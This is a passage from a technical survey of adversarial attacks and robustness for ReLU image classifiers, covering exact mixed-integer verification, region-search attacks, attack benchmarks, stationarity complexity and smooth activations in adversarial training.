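3. With $u$ fixed off, the highest possible $m$ is 0.5, and the network really does reach 0.5 at $(-3,-1)$.

Solving three linear programs therefore finds an adversarial example and proves that no point within the budget has a higher $m$, without needing to branch on $v$.

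Tight bounds $l$ and $h$ matter because they show which units are stable. The mixed-integer method computes rough bounds first and refines them only where that could improve the encoding. For one digit classifier, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Computing the bounds over all valid images, instead of only those within the budget, raised this to 58 seconds, not counting an initial hour of preparation. The method handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

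Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is harder when no budget limits its size. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) looked for the smallest $L_1$ perturbation without a budget, and only its smaller MNIST networks were manageable with every encoding it compared.

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2021), in *Linear Program Powered Attack*, estimated how many patterns occur near an image by sampling random points within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.05 of each of 100 digits. They counted the units that switched and the distinct patterns. All the networks had two hidden layers of 100 units.

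| Training | Units that switched (average) | Possible on/off combinations | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.54 | 24 million | 541 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 14.89 | 30,000 | 198 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 7.94 | 246 | 49 |
| Provably robust, budget 0.1 | 4.32 | 20 | 14 |

Robust training leaves fewer unstable units, which helps explain why exact solvers can handle some large robust networks. The last two columns differ partly because some on/off combinations are impossible. In the square around $(-3,0)$, for example, $u$ can be on only if $x_2>0$ and $v$ only if $x_2<-0.5$, so the two are never on together. A mixed-integer solver may still waste time on such combinations. The true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because random sampling misses small regions.

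### Checking a single point

An attack might stop at a local optimum, where no small move improves its objective. Even recognising a local optimum can be hard, because up to $2^k$ regions may meet at a point where $k$ units have an input of exactly zero.

Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a point is approximately stationary. A point is Clarke stationary if its Clarke subdifferential contains the zero vector. Fréchet stationarity is stricter, and for continuous piecewise-affine functions it is equivalent to being a local minimum. Testing for approximate stationarity is NP-hard in the Clarke case and coNP-hard in the Fréchet case. Tian and So left open whether the problem becomes easier when the number of inputs is fixed.

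*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) addresses that question. For a function written as a maximum of minimums of affine functions, with $d$ inputs and a description of length $s$, the tests can run in time $s^{O(d)}$. The exponent must grow at least in proportion to $d$, assuming that no algorithm can find $k$ mutually connected points in a graph of $N$ points in time $\rho(k)N^{o(k)}$ for any computable function $\rho$. The problem is therefore tractable when $d$ is small, but a digit image has 784 inputs.

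The clique assumption used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in 2026. Ye points out that the refutation does not provide a clique algorithm fast enough to break the lower bound. Another 2026 result gave faster clique algorithms, but their exponent still grows in proportion to $k$. So the lower bound has not been broken, but it has less support than before. The NP-hardness proofs do not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

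Ye applies the theory to training losses as functions of the weights, not to attacks. But a ReLU network can compute any such formula, because $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and a minimum can be written similarly. The hardness therefore extends to a network's output as a function of its input. A fast test that always recognised a local optimum would imply P = NP. Tian and So give an efficient algorithm for a weaker question, whether a point is near an approximately stationary one.

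### Randomised region search

Croce and Hein's attack solves the region programs exactly but visits only some of the regions. The version in their experiments works as follows.

1. Take DeepFool's adversarial example and move it back along the line to the original image until it reaches the decision boundary.
2. Solve the program for the region that contains the original image.
3. Keep ten adversarial examples, each no more than 1.5 times as far from the original as the best one. Pick random points around each, find the region of each point and solve its program.
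4. Pick random points around the best adversarial example and do the same.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice with a smaller search radius.

This search visits at most 1,531 regions. Moving directly from one region to its neighbour is difficult because the solution of a region's program usually lies where several faces meet, and the number of neighbouring regions there grows exponentially. Random points fall more often into large regions, which helps a limited search cover more of the input space.

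They call the attack gradient-free because it does not follow the gradient of a loss. It still needs the network's weights, and the rows of $V$ in each program are input gradients of the logits. Unlike gradient-based attacks, it also uses the limits within which those gradients are valid.

### Comparison with exact optima

Croce and Hein trained two tiny digit classifiers to measure how far attacks are from the true minimum. One has a hidden layer of 50 units, and the other has hidden layers of 50 and 15. They used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact smallest $L_2$ perturbation for the first 50 MNIST test images. The table gives the size of each attack's perturbation divided by this minimum.

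| Attack | One layer: mean | One layer: worst | Two layers: mean | Two layers: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |

Region search found the exact optimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about two seconds per image on the first network and half a second on the second. The mixed-integer solver took more than 1,000 seconds per image, but Croce and Hein had reimplemented it and say their version may be slow.

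The other attacks did badly on a minority of images, which their averages don't show. Carlini–Wagner on the one-layer network and L-BFGS on the two-layer network were close to optimal on about 70% of images and clearly worse on the other 30%. An attack with a mean ratio of 1.02 can therefore still overstate the robustness of one image by a third. The ranking also depends on the network, since L-BFGS was the worst attack on one and the best after region search on the other.

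These 50 images are weak evidence about larger networks. On 18 fully connected classifiers with up to 10,240 hidden units, the average ratio of Carlini–Wagner's perturbation size to region search's was between 1.013 and 1.090 on 16 models and slightly below 1 on the other two. On one of those two, the average excludes the 61 of 500 images on which Carlini–Wagner failed. On some images, Carlini–Wagner's perturbation was less than a third as large as region search's, so region search can be far from the optimum too.

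Repeating the region search helped only partly. Croce and Hein took 79 images on which the Carlini–Wagner attack had beaten region search by more than 5% and ran the search seven times, each time starting from its previous result. The search ended up ahead on 24 of these images.

### Scaling up the search

The quadratic program has one constraint per hidden unit, so a network with 2.9 million units and 3,072 inputs would need a matrix of almost nine billion numbers. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, avoid storing this matrix by using a solver that needs only its products with vectors, which automatic differentiation computes through forward and backward passes. The solver works on the dual problem, whose value never exceeds the region's true minimum distance. Once that value exceeds the best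 distance found so far, the region cannot contain a closer adversarial example, and the attack moves to another region.

The largest difference from other attacks came on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations. The table shows the network's accuracy on 500 images under $L_2$ attacks.

| $L_2$ budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner | Region search |
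|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

At a budget of 2.0, the best gradient attack fails on more than half the images, while region search breaks almost all of them. The starting point of the search may contribute to this result, along with solving region programs. This version starts from training images of other classes, which the network assigns to another class, and moves towards the original image, whereas PGD and Carlini–Wagner start at or near the original. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

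On CIFAR-10, region search lost its advantage. Across three models and five budgets, it left accuracy on average 0.6 percentage points above the lowest that any attack achieved, compared with 0.4 points for Carlini–Wagner. On two networks with 2.9 million units, accuracy under region search and under PGD with 1,000 restarts differed by at most three points on 100 images. Region search was also slower, taking 150 hours for 500 images on one smaller CIFAR-10 network, compared with 55 for Carlini–Wagner and 18 for PGD with 10,000 restarts at a single budget.

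Seck and colleagues use the gradient to choose which regions to search. Their attack, LiPPA, fixes the on/off variables of the mixed-integer program to the current region's pattern, which leaves a linear program. After solving it, LiPPA takes small gradient steps until the pattern changes, then solves the linear program for the new region. Successful searches took 0.25 to 2.5 seconds on average, and failed searches took 16 to 37 seconds. For one convolutional network, a mixed-integer solver had determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the budget. Of the first 1,000 images, 3.6% were misclassified or had such an example, and LiPPA's corresponding figure was 3.2%. If started at $(-3,0)$ in the example network, LiPPA would stall as PGD does.

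### Ranking attacks when the optimum is unknown

Current image classifiers are mostly too large for exact solvers, so AttackBench's optimality score uses a pool of attacks as its reference. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack in the pool found, and from these it draws the pool's curve of robust accuracy against budget. Cinà and colleagues define an attack's score on one model as

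$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A^*},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the pool's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 100%.

The score does not measure how much larger an attack's perturbations are than the pool's smallest. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the pool's smallest perturbations for them are 1 and 2. An attack that finds 1.2 and 2 scores 80%. If a third image needs a perturbation of 10 and the attack finds that too, its score rises to 98.8%, although it is no better on the first image. A few very robust images can push every score towards 100%. Scores are useful for ranking attacks on the same models, but they are not comparable with the ratios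 to the exact optimum in Croce and Hein's experiment.

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks and gives each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. These are the highest average scores on five CIFAR-10 models, with the lowest for comparison.

| Distance | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD in the ART library, 25.6% |
| $L_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | BIM in the ART library, 22.6% |
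| $L_\infty$ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | BB in the Foolbox library, 32.0% |

BIM is PGD without a random start, and PDPGD is a variant of PGD that also adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs. DDN adjusts the direction and size of the perturbation separately. BB, by Brendel and colleagues, searches for minimum-norm perturbations. For $L_0$, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet.

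Some of the low scores come from settings rather than the algorithms. ART's Auto-PGD runs five random starts by default instead of one, which uses up the passes before it has tried smaller budgets. On ImageNet with $L_\infty$, Auto-PGD scored 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy, and 97.0% in another library, which used the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks separate the step size from the size of the gradient, and none that ranked first uses a fixed step size.

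No attack reached 100%, so even the best missed smaller perturbations that others found. Scionis and colleagues therefore build ensembles. Their algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives extra passes to whichever attack raises the average score most per pass. They chose the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. The table shows the number of test models on which an ensemble scored at least as high as AutoAttack.

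| Distance | With 4,000 passes | With 12,000 passes | Largest gain over AutoAttack with 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 2.05 points |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 4.75 points |
| $L_\infty$ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.95 points |

The $L_2$ result is the strongest, because the ensemble needed 4,000 passes for the whole curve, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 for a single budget. But the comparison favours the ensembles in two ways. First, AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Second, the pool of attacks that defines 100% includes every attack in the ensembles but not AutoAttack. An ensemble that ran the whole pool at full length would therefore score 100%, even if the pool's best results were far from the true minimum.

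A pool's optimum for each image is only as good as the pool's best attack on that image. If a classifier's gradients misled every attack in the pool, the attacks could all give similar results and score highly while missing much closer adversarial examples. Adding an attack that found those examples would lower the earlier scores, even though the old attacks and the classifier had not changed.

Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven attacks with exact solutions for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that the pool overestimated the minimum distance by only 2% to 5% on average. The pool's distances also explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact ones, so the error was predictable. On the $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network, however, an earlier study that combined the best results of 11 attacks measured 35% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 1.5. Region search alone reduced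 this to 25.8%, which is still only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

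## Replacing ReLU with smooth activations

Stronger attacks can cope with kinks, but a network's designer can also remove the kinks by choosing a smooth activation function. This could help both attackers and defenders. Attackers use gradients to find adversarial examples, and defenders who train on adversarial examples use gradients both to make the examples and to update the weights.

### Three smooth activations

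| Activation | Formula | Maximum second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | Infinite |
| Softplus with sharpness $a$ | $\frac1a\log(1+e^{az})$ | $a/4$ |
| SiLU, or Swish, with sharpness $a$ | $z/(1+e^{-az})$ | $a/2$ |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | 0.80 |

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. SiLU usually has $a=1$, which gives a maximum of 0.5. The maxima for all the smooth activations in the table occur at $z=0$.

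The maximum second derivative is the fastest rate at which the slope changes. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so this rate is treated as infinite. Softplus's slope rises from 0 to 1 gradually, going from 0.1 to 0.9 as $z$ increases by $4.4/a$. A larger $a$ makes this rise steeper and brings softplus closer to ReLU. The two functions differ most at $z=0$, by $\log 2/a$, which is 0.69 for $a=1$ and 0.069 for $a=10$.

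### What the attacker gains

Replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained network changes the classifier as well as its gradients. With $a=1$ in the example network, the margin at the origin rises from 1.5 to 2.46, and the lowest margin within an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 is 0.44, so no adversarial examples remain within that budget. But softplus is larger than ReLU everywhere, so it raises $m$ at every input, which favours one class. At $(-3,0)$, where the other class is correct, the $L_\infty$ distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks from 0.92 to 0.57. A fair comparison therefore requires training a separate network with each activation.

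With $a=10$ the classifier barely changes. From the origin, PGD with steps of 0.4 visits the same points as before and succeeds at the third step. The bend in $v$ is now smooth but only about 0.2 wide in $x_2$, so a step of 0.4 still jumps over it. From $(-3,0)$, the smooth activation helps the attacker. The ReLU network's gradient is zero there, while the softplus network's is about $(4\times10^{-9},-3\times10^{-4})$. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it takes full steps and again succeeds at the third.

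Limited numerical precision can bring the flat regions back. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RCR-AF* that $e^{-az}$ overflows in 32-bit arithmetic when $z$ is below about $-88.7/a$, or $-3.2$ for $a=28$, and the computed slope is then exactly zero. Their activation is softplus with its input clipped to a fixed range. At the upper limit of that range, the slope drops from almost 1 to 0, so the clipping adds a kink about as abrupt as ReLU's.

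### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A defender can use PGD to train a network as well as to test it. Mądry and colleagues write this adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the average runs over the training data. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack. Each training update has four steps.

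1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as constants.
4. Update the weights.

The network's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attack in step 2. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. When they trained it on seven-step PGD examples instead, its accuracy under seven-step PGD was 50.0%.

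### Danskin's theorem at a kink

Step 3 ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is legitimate. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst case. If the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$, then $\phi$ changes in any direction $h$ at the rate

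$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of worst perturbations. If there is only one, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary weight gradient at that perturbation.

ReLU breaks the continuity condition. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the problem points have measure zero, so training "will never encounter" them. They also point out that the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

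The argument that kinks have measure zero is weak here too, because attacks tend to end near them. In the example network, let $c$ be the bias of unit $v$, currently $-1$. The worst point within a budget of 1 is $(-1,c/2)$, which is on the kink. The margin there is $c/2-0.5$, so the worst-case margin rises at a rate of 0.5 as $c$ increases. The backward pass at that point instead returns $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$, which is 0 under the standard setting $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=0$ and 3 if $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=1$. It also returns 0 if the attack stops just short of the kink, and 3 if the attack stops just past it.

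With softplus and $a=10$, the worst point moves to about $(-1,-0.42)$. The slope of $v$ there is $\tfrac16$, and the backward pass returns $3\times\tfrac16=0.5$, which agrees with the theorem. At $(-1,-0.4)$, which PGD reaches after three steps, the backward pass returns 0.36 for the softplus network and 0 for the ReLU network. In a large network, such errors may partly cancel across units and images, which would help explain why adversarial training still works with ReLU.

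### Jumps that smooth activations cannot remove

The maximum over perturbations creates kinks of its own. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one weight $\theta$, an input of 1 and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. With a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|})$. Its slope jumps at $\theta=0$ from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, although the unperturbed loss is smooth.

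This example also exposes a gap in the argument of Mądry and colleagues. They state that moving against the weight gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that moving along the gradient raises it, which does not imply the claim when several perturbations tie for worst. At $\theta=0$ the loss does not depend on the input, so all perturbations tie. With a budget of 1.2, the perturbation $+1.2$ gives a gradient of 1.1, so the update makes $\theta$ negative. The worst perturbation is then $-1.2$, and the worst-case loss rises by 0.1 for each unit that $\theta$ falls.

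For networks in general, Liu and colleagues bound the difference between the adversarial training gradients at two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}+D_{\theta\theta}+D_{\theta x}.$$

$L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ bound how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and the input, respectively. The $D$ terms bound its sudden jumps and are zero for smooth activations. The gradient can still jump in a smooth network because the term $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ does not shrink as the two weight settings get closer. These jumps can be larger when the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is larger.

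The bound also suggests that an activation can be too sharp. Replacing ReLU with a very sharp softplus removes the $D$ terms, but $L_{\theta x}$ grows with the activation's second derivative, whose peak rises with sharpness. The bound is only an upper limit, so the best sharpness has to be found by experiment.

### Smooth adversarial training on ImageNet

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports results for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet against a one-step attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and tested against 200-step PGD. In the first four rows of the table, the network always uses ReLU in the forward pass, and only the slope used in the backward pass changes. The replacement slope is the derivative of softplus with $a=10$.

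| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU's own slope | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Softplus slope when making adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Softplus slope when updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Softplus slope for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU network | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU network | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Better adversarial examples during training account for 1.5 points of the gain in robust accuracy, and better weight updates account for 2.8. Part of the first gain is available without softplus, since training against a two-step attack raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Training the ReLU network for twice as long did not replace the second gain, because it raised accuracy without attack by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

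More than half of SiLU's 9.3-point advantage appears only when the forward pass changes too, so better gradients for a ReLU network cannot explain all of it. SiLU and softplus also differ from ReLU in giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To rule out this difference as the explanation, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs and still gained 7.3 points over ReLU.

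Their most direct evidence on kinks comes from ELU, an activation equal to $z$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^z-1)$ for negative ones. Its slope is $\alpha$ just left of zero and 1 to the right, so it is smooth only when $\alpha=1$. Robust accuracy was 41.1% at $\alpha=1$ and fell steadily to 33.2% at $\alpha=2$. A variant that stays smooth for every $\alpha$ lost only 0.5 points over the same range.

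The measured robustness gap between ReLU (33.0%) and SiLU (42.3%) may understate the true gap, since any kinks that mislead PGD would inflate the ReLU figure more. In a one-step test, using the softplus slope in the attack lowered an adversarially trained ReLU network's accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%. The SiLU network showed no obvious gradient masking. Its accuracy levelled off as attack steps rose from 5 to 200, and a budget of 16/255 broke it completely.

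On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse. Their training error was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, so those networks had trouble fitting even the training data.

SiLU still worked well at scale on ImageNet. EfficientNet-L1, a large network that used SiLU, reached 58.6% robust accuracy. The best earlier result was 47.0%, from a ResNet-152, which has a weaker architecture but also used a smooth activation, softplus. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) mentions a separate study of training settings that also found smooth activations more robust than ReLU.

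### A peak between 4 and 10

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the best sharpness in three families of functions. The first is softplus. Differentiating it and multiplying by $z$ gives the second, SiLU, and doing the same to SiLU gives the third, whose maximum second derivative is $a$. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for many values of $a$ in each family and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

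The three families gave different curves when robust accuracy was plotted against $a$, but the curves nearly coincided when it was plotted against the maximum second derivative, for values below 15. Robust accuracy rose until the maximum second derivative reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. The same range was best for a wider network, for two other training methods and for CIFAR-100.

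| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU, $a=1$ | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, $a=28$ | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| SiLU, $a=14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The tuned functions gained about 3 points over ReLU and GELU. Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance, but the same peak appeared in several experiments, which is less likely to be chance. SiLU's poor result at $a=1$ agrees with Xie and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 and suggests that it was too smooth there.

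The maximum second derivative does not determine robustness on its own. ELU has a higher maximum than GELU, yet it scored 8.6 points lower. The range may also be specific to the CIFAR datasets, because the SiLU that gained 9.3 points on ImageNet had a maximum of only 0.5.

### Flatness, expressiveness and capacity

Yu and colleagues explain the fall beyond 10 by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and earlier work links flat minima to better robustness on new data. For a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to a first-layer weight $w$ is

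$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w^2}=\big(q\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,q\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2,$$

where $x$ is the input that $w$ multiplies, $z$ the unit's total input, $\sigma$ the activation, $q$ the unit's outgoing weight and $f-y$ the prediction error. A larger $\sigma''$ can therefore make the loss more sharply curved.

The link is not simple, because a sharper softplus has a taller but narrower peak in $\sigma''$, and the area under the peak is always 1. The flatness measure squares the curvature of each weight before averaging, so a few large values have more influence. It was lowest when the maximum of $\sigma''$ was between 4 and 10, which matches the peak in robustness. However, the flatness measurements come from networks trained without adversarial examples, so the match does not show that the robust networks had flatter minima.

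For maxima below 4, they propose that the activation is too close to linear and the network cannot express complicated functions. Accuracy without attack did fall in that range. But softplus satisfies

$$\tfrac1a\log(1+e^{az})=\tfrac1a\,\mathrm{softplus}(az),$$

where softplus on the right has sharpness 1. In a fully connected network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by $a$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $a$ therefore turns one sharpness into another. The two networks can represent exactly the same functions, and SiLU has the same property. What differs is which functions training reaches, starting from weights of the usual size and with a penalty on large ones. This would also explain why the best range could move from one dataset or architecture to another.

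The *RCR-AF* paper gives nearly the opposite explanation for the benefits of its clipped softplus. Yu and colleagues argue that clipping lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and that lower complexity improves robustness on new data. Their upper bound on the complexity keeps falling as $a$ rises, so it does not explain why robustness peaked and then declined in the later study by three of the same researchers.

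Better attacks during training are the most clearly supported of the proposed causes, because Xie and colleagues changed only the attack's gradient and saw an effect, though a small one. Flatness and expressiveness might account for more, but no experiment described here varies one while holding the other fixed.

### A comparison that favours ReLU

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared eleven activations on CIFAR-10 and concluded that ReLU was usually best. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on PGD examples and noisy images, then tested it with FGSM at a budget of about 8/255.

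| Activation | Fixed learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 67.96% | 50.67% |
| RReLU | 67.00% | 57.60% |
| TELU | 52.40% | 53.74% |
| Softplus | Below ReLU | 58.86% |

RReLU is a ReLU with a small random slope for negative inputs, so it also has a kink. TELU is a smooth function close to ReLU. With a decaying learning rate, softplus beat ReLU by 8 points and a smooth variant of ELU beat it by 7. ReLU's own score changed by 17 points between the two schedules, which is more than the gap between ReLU and the best alternative under either schedule.

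FGSM is also too weak an attack to rank the activations by robustness. Dang and colleagues added random noise to the test images as well, to disrupt the perturbations. An attack that averaged its gradients over such noise would probably lower the scores, and might lower them by different amounts for different activations. The study provides better evidence that training settings matter than that ReLU is more robust.

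### Smoothing the loss for sparse attacks

The training loss can also be made smoother without changing the activation. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies training against $L_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. Strong sparse attacks take many steps to compute, so the paper tries to speed up training by using one-step attacks.

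Zhong and colleagues found that plain one-step training failed through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training. One of their networks correctly classified 90.4% of one-step adversarial images and 77.5% of clean images, but 0% of images under a strong set of sparse attacks. Shrinking the one-step perturbations did not reveal the adversarial examples that the attack had missed. The researchers conclude that the one-step attack changed the wrong pixels, whereas under $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets one-step attacks usually fail because their changes are the wrong size.

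They connect this to jumps in the weight gradient. Like the bound of Liu and colleagues, theirs grows with the distance between the worst perturbations at two nearby weight settings. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image are at most 3.5 apart in $L_2$ distance. Under their training budget of 120 pixels, or 360 colour values, the distance can reach about 27, because the two perturbations may change entirely different pixels.

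Their remedy combines soft labels, which replace the targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest with less extreme values, and a trade-off loss, which mixes the loss on clean images with the loss on adversarial ones. They prove that soft labels can only lower their upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights, and that the trade-off loss lowers their upper bound on the gradient's jumps. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 pixels.

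| Training | Attack steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.0% |
| Trade-off loss only | 1 | 2.6% |
| Soft labels only | 1 | 29.3% |
| Soft labels, trade-off loss and added noise | 1 | 63.0% |
| Plain | 20 | 36.2% |
| Soft labels, trade-off loss and added noise | 20 | 65.5% |

The full one-step method took 50 minutes and the full 20-step method took more than five hours, and their results differed by 2.5 points. Smoothing is probably not the only reason the method works. The trade-off loss, which targets the gradient's jumps, gave almost no improvement on its own, while soft labels helped much more. The same additions raised the result of 20-step training by 29 points, so they do more than compensate for a weak attack.
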